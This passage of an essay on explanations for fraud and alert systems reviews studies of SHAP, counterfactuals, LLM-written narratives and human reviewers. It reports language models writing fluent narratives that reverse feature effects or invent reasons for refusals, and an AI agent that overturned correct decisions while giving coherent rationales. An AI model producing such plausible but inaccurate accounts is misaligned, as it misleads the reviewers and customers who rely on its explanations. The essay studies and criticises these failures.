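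The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. The overall SHAP chart did worst, partly because it contained nothing about the customer. The experts were evenly divided on whether the individual SHAP chart would help someone contest the refusal, while a small majority thought the counterfactuals would. But they mostly thought neither would let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts gave much the same answers whether the model had rejected a bad risk or wrongly rejected a good one.

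Nine people's answers can't settle what the law requires, but they are more relevant to the CJEU's test than the ranking is, because the court asked for information that a person can understand and use. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately left presentation out of their scores, so SHAP may be the best of the ten methods for an engineer's file but still produce a poor explanation for a customer.

### Narratives written by language models

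One remedy is to have a language model turn the SHAP values into ordinary sentences, as OCBC does for its analysts. This adds another step at which the reasons can change. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a narrative that attributed a borrower's high risk to her age, her income and her plan to start a business. According to the attributions given to the language model, all three had lowered her risk. The narrative also left out the size of the loan, which had raised her risk. It was fluent and put her in the right risk category, so a busy reviewer would probably have accepted it. This single example does not show how common such errors are.

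*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compares narratives by several language models with the SHAP values behind them, using credit and employment data. The two small models got the direction of a feature's effect right only 71% to 76% of the time, so a narrative that mentioned four features would get about one backwards. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did much better. The most common mistakes were believable statements that contradicted the SHAP values. Sometimes a narrative reflected the language model's prior assumptions. GPT-4o mini, for instance, put the state of a borrower's current account first regardless of its actual rank. When nothing in the data seemed to support a refusal, a model might invent a reason, which is especially worrying for false alarms.

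The clinical system in *NEURON* (2026) did better. The features its narratives mentioned accounted for 94% of the total SHAP credit. But that figure measures only coverage, and a narrative can mention a feature yet misstate whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

Software can catch many of these mistakes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model extracts each claim about a feature's rank, direction and value from the draft narrative. The system compares the claims with the SHAP table and sends corrections back to the model that wrote the draft. A bank that uses narratives has little excuse for skipping such a check, particularly if it uses a small model to save money. But passing the check only shows that the narrative matches the SHAP table. If the table depends on a badly chosen comparison group, the narrative will have the same problem.

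### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. The bank's rule about devices and transfers could be a scorecard that gives one point for a new device, one for a foreign transfer, and raises an alert at two points. The bank could then show the customer the whole calculation without choosing a comparison group. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP behaves as people expect when a model is additive, meaning each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the other features.

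The evidence is mixed on how much this reduces detection. Across Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time and the best tree-based model 82.7%. The difference is modest, but the datasets were general ones, and accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If an event occurs in 0.1% of cases, a system that never raises an alert is right 99.9% of the time.

In money laundering, using a readable model could reduce accuracy more. Shahbazi and colleagues' graph model had a precision of 65%, averaged over all possible catch rates, compared with 38% for a strong tree-based model that did not use the links between accounts. Neither model is readable, so this comparison does not directly measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose. But a simple scorecard would also ignore those links unless someone designed features to capture them. OCBC's model also outperformed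 the bank's older written rules, though a new scorecard trained on the same data might have done so too.

Readable models can sometimes avoid losing accuracy when their designers know what pattern to look for. Shahbazi and colleagues cite GARG-AML, a readable score for detecting smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into many small transfers. At some thresholds it matched or beat tree-based and graph models, and it needed no labelled cases. The Saudi sepsis alert was also readable and useful. Readable models work less well when nobody knows the pattern in advance. Length also limits readability, since most customers could not follow a scorecard with 280 lines.

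The loss in detection is easiest to justify when software acts before anyone has looked at the case, because the model's calculation is then the only basis for the action. A bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically should therefore use a model whose calculation it can show to the customer. If the bank uses the model only to select accounts for an analyst to investigate, it can reasonably use a more complex one, as long as the analyst closes an account only for reasons she has checked and can state herself.

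## Whether explanations help people find false alarms

An explanation of an alert might help an analyst recognise and stop a false alarm, or it might persuade her that the software was right. In experiments with fraud analysts, security analysts and clinicians, explanations have often made reviewers more confident, but there is little evidence that they help reviewers identify false alarms.

### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

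Two studies tested the same three professional fraud analysts on payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model approved the payments it scored as safe and rejected the riskiest, and the analysts decided most of the cases in between.

Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, first showed the analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation of the score from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the details alone, 51% with the score and 57% to 60% with explanations. Half the payments were fraudulent, so with the score alone they did about as well as guessing. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

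Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) repeated the test under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They kept the true fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They used 500 payments per condition. They added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

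| What the analysts saw | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 seconds |
| With SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 58 seconds |
| With random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 seconds |
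| With irrelevant details | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 seconds |

This time, the analysts worked faster and rejected fewer legitimate payments when they had the score. The real explanations slowed them down without significantly improving their decisions. With LIME, they rejected fewer legitimate payments than with the score alone, but they also caught less fraud, and the fake explanations had much the same effect. The analysts had probably become more willing to approve payments, rather than better at finding false alarms.

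They said they were certain of their decision more often with real explanations, though, at 27% to 36% of the time compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the fake explanations as poor, yet their decisions hardly changed.

The study tested only three people, who went through the conditions in a fixed order and didn't learn which decisions had been wrong. They also saw mainly payments that the model classified with low confidence, where explanations may have added little. Analysts who got regular feedback might learn to use explanations better.

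The different fraud rates may partly explain why the two studies disagree. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when targets were common. In one experiment, people missed over half the targets when 10% of images contained one. An experiment in which half the cases are fraudulent is therefore a poor guide to how analysts will treat a queue of mostly honest customers.

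### Security analysts and planted mistakes

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product on 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). One group worked without help. Another saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and its written reasons. This group knew that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

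The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue, a harmless email marked as malicious and a malicious email marked as harmless. Bono invented plausible reasons for both labels.

Analysts who saw the agent's reasons accepted its false alarm 54% of the time, while those working without help misjudged the same kind of email 48% of the time. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The effect was much clearer for the threat the agent missed, which 46% of the assisted analysts overlooked, compared with 17% of the others. When the agent correctly marked an email as harmless, assisted analysts agreed 86% of the time, whereas analysts without help judged only 65% of those emails correctly. The agent therefore prevented many false alarms when it was right, but its reasons didn't help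 analysts notice its mistakes.

Bono concludes that the analysts were not rubber-stamping the "malicious" verdicts, since they spent longer on malicious emails and accepted the false alarm about as often as unassisted analysts did. That conclusion is reasonable, but over half of the assisted analysts still accepted the false alarm after reading the reasons and knowing the agent's precision. Nobody saw the verdicts without the reasons, so the trial can't show what the reasons contributed. Most of the reported speed gain came from the agent sorting the emails so that analysts could skip those it labelled harmless.

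A smaller study by Rajhans (2026), *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had stronger results in favour of explanations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with only the AI's confidence shown, 71% with a few sentences of reasons, 78% with counterfactuals, and 82% with a confidence bar and optional reasons. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

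Counterfactuals may have helped because they named something an analyst could check, such as whether the sender's internet address was on a list of known threats. The less experienced participants sometimes accepted the written reasons without questioning them. The test was small, with four alerts per style, and participants always had some AI output. The accuracy figures also don't show whether people dismissed more false alarms or just confirmed more real threats.

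### What the money-mule system measured

OCBC's results come from a working bank, where the share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89% while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. By those figures, false alerts fell from about 82 a month to about 33.

The bank introduced a new detector and written narratives together, so this large improvement in detection isn't evidence that the explanations worked. The narratives could also have done harm by persuading analysts to confirm false alerts, which would raise the 89% figure too.

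The evidence on the narratives themselves is qualitative. The bank's three analysts said in feedback sessions that the narratives made alerts easier to assess and pointed out warning signs they didn't usually monitor. Zhang and colleagues also asked evaluators to score narratives for 20 alerts, and those from the language model the bank chose averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. But all 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test included no false alarms. The bank tells the language model to list red flags, so it will list them for an honest customer too, and nobody has measured how often analysts still recognize that such a customer is honest.

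An explanation can argue fluently for the wrong conclusion. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had an AI agent investigate simulated payments that a fraud model was unsure about. The agent could look up the payment details, the model's SHAP values, related accounts and similar past cases before writing a verdict with reasons. It was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the original model. In most of their disagreements, the agent replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale each time. No human reviewers took part, but anyone who judged the agent by how well its reasons read would have had no warning of these errors.

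### Why people accept wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separately how explanations affected people's responses to correct and wrong advice, and cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

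Even a small rise in acceptance matters when most alerts are false. Suppose analysts at the example bank, which has 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, responded this way. With explanations, they would confirm alerts on about 42 more fraudsters and 230 more honest customers. The 230 figure is uncertain because it depends on the 2.3-point difference, but a test that detected only the increase in correct confirmations would make the explanations look successful.

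Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, 66% of the tutors' decisions and 76% of the public's were also wrong, significantly more than without AI. When the AI gave written reasons, the tutors' advantage over the public was no longer significant.

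Studies of clinicians mostly test diagnoses rather than ward alarms, but they find the same weakness. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

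In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians saw AI predictions, with explanations, of whether patients needed hospital care. They agreed with the AI 86% of the time on average, and often agreed when it was wrong. The more experienced clinicians agreed more often, the opposite of the pattern among radiologists, though ten people are too few to settle the question. The AI's mistakes tended to be on harder cases, which may account for some of the clinicians' errors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes toward AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

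### Designs that make reviewers think first

Some designs try to prevent this by making people examine the evidence before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several in 2021, including one that made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than they did with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts this approach with teaching people how reliable the system is.

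A bank could have the analyst look at the payments and write down her first impression before the software shows its score, its red flags and its recent precision. Rajhans also recommends showing evidence against the alert and the model's blind spots, such as a type of device missing from its training data. These steps would take more time per case.

Explanations can also make people more sceptical. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found signs that people agreed less with an inaccurate model when they saw which features influenced its predictions. That would help with low-precision alerts if reviewers rejected the false ones in particular, rather than more alerts overall.

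### Whether fewer appeals is a good result

On 10 November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced an experiment with 859 British adults, reported in ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

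Participants rated their trust and intention to appeal on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read about the recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

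The researchers present this as a way to strengthen the legitimacy of court decisions. If the rulings were right, this would be a good result, because people would avoid the cost of hopeless appeals. But the announcement doesn't compare correct rulings with mistaken ones. Participants had no facts of their own to check, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would help someone who had been wronged. Respect played a large role, which suggests that a polite explanation of a bad decision might reassure people just as well, as Metikoš warned.

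How much explanations help or hinder the search for false alarms depends heavily on precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a company closes 1,000 accounts, and explanations cut the share of customers who appeal from 40% to 30%, equally among the honest and the guilty. If 89% of the closures are correct, 11 fewer honest customers appeal. If only 15% are correct, 85 fewer do. A good explanation should lead more honest customers and fewer guilty ones to appeal, because the honest can see what to dispute. The total number of appeals could then rise.

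Appeals have some value even when they fail. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes between two benefits of letting people contest decisions, correcting errors and respecting people's dignity. An explanation may serve someone's dignity by making her feel respected, but it doesn't correct the error in her case if she then decides not to appeal.

### What appeal figures leave out

Nobody publishes good figures on how often flagged people ask for an explanation, appeal and win. In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of what happened to people whose legal matters AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluations instead relied on the systems' operators to report how much time they had saved and whether they liked the results.

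The available figures, such as the reversal rate at EU dispute bodies and the win rate in Stewart's legal disputes, cover only people who complained, so even a high success rate is weak evidence about everyone else. If a bank closes 1,000 accounts, 20 customers appeal and 10 win, the bank knows that 10 closures were wrong and 10 were right, but the error rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. To narrow that range, the bank would have to recheck a random sample of the closures that customers didn't appeal. Michigan learned how often its fraud findings were wrong because it rechecked them whether or not the claimant had complained.

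### A decisive experiment

A convincing test would use real reviewers and a random sample of real alerts, so that the share of correct alerts matches daily work. Independent investigators would first establish which alerts were false, without seeing the model's explanation. Every reviewer would see the case file and be told what share of the system's alerts are correct, for example 15 in 100, and half the reviewers would also see an explanation.

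The control group needs the precision figure because that figure alone might produce most of the benefit. A reviewer who knows that most alerts are false has a reason to look for an innocent account of the facts, and the figure is easy to provide in one sentence. Bono's analysts got precision, verdicts and reasons together, so the trial could not separate their effects. It would also be worth giving a third group irrelevant explanations, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did.

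The main results would be correct reversals, where a reviewer dismisses a false alert, and wrong reversals, where a reviewer dismisses a true one. The table gives invented results for 1,000 alerts, 850 of them false.

| What reviewers see | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | All decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 510 of 850 (60%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 63.0% |
| Precision and explanation A | 595 of 850 (70%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 71.5% |
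| Precision and explanation B | 595 of 850 (70%) | 42 of 150 (28%) | 70.3% |

Explanation A helps reviewers find false alarms. Explanation B mostly makes them more willing to dismiss any alert, which the organisation could probably have achieved by telling them to dismiss more. Overall accuracy is nearly the same for both because so few alerts are true.

The same scarcity means the experiment needs many alerts. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong reversals from 20% to 28% would require about 440 true alerts in each group, or nearly 3,000 alerts in all, and more if a few reviewers made all the decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues had about 75 fraudulent payments in each condition. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a test of security alerts with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it for future work.

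Researchers could save money by using a higher proportion of true alerts than a real queue contains, but reviewers might then behave differently. The system's accuracy can also affect a trial's results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated trials in which judges paid less attention to less accurate recommendations, and found that a trial with an inaccurate algorithm would underestimate how much a more accurate one changes decisions.

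A trial would randomly assign flagged people to receive different notices, then count appeals and successful appeals separately for those rightly and wrongly flagged. The organisation could not withhold an explanation the law requires, so the control group would get the legal minimum plus the precision figure. A delivery platform could test whether adding the list of disputed deliveries to a suspension notice helps couriers like Tomasz, provided the law doesn't already require the list. The platform would also have to investigate a random sample of the couriers who never replied, since some would be honest people who had given up.
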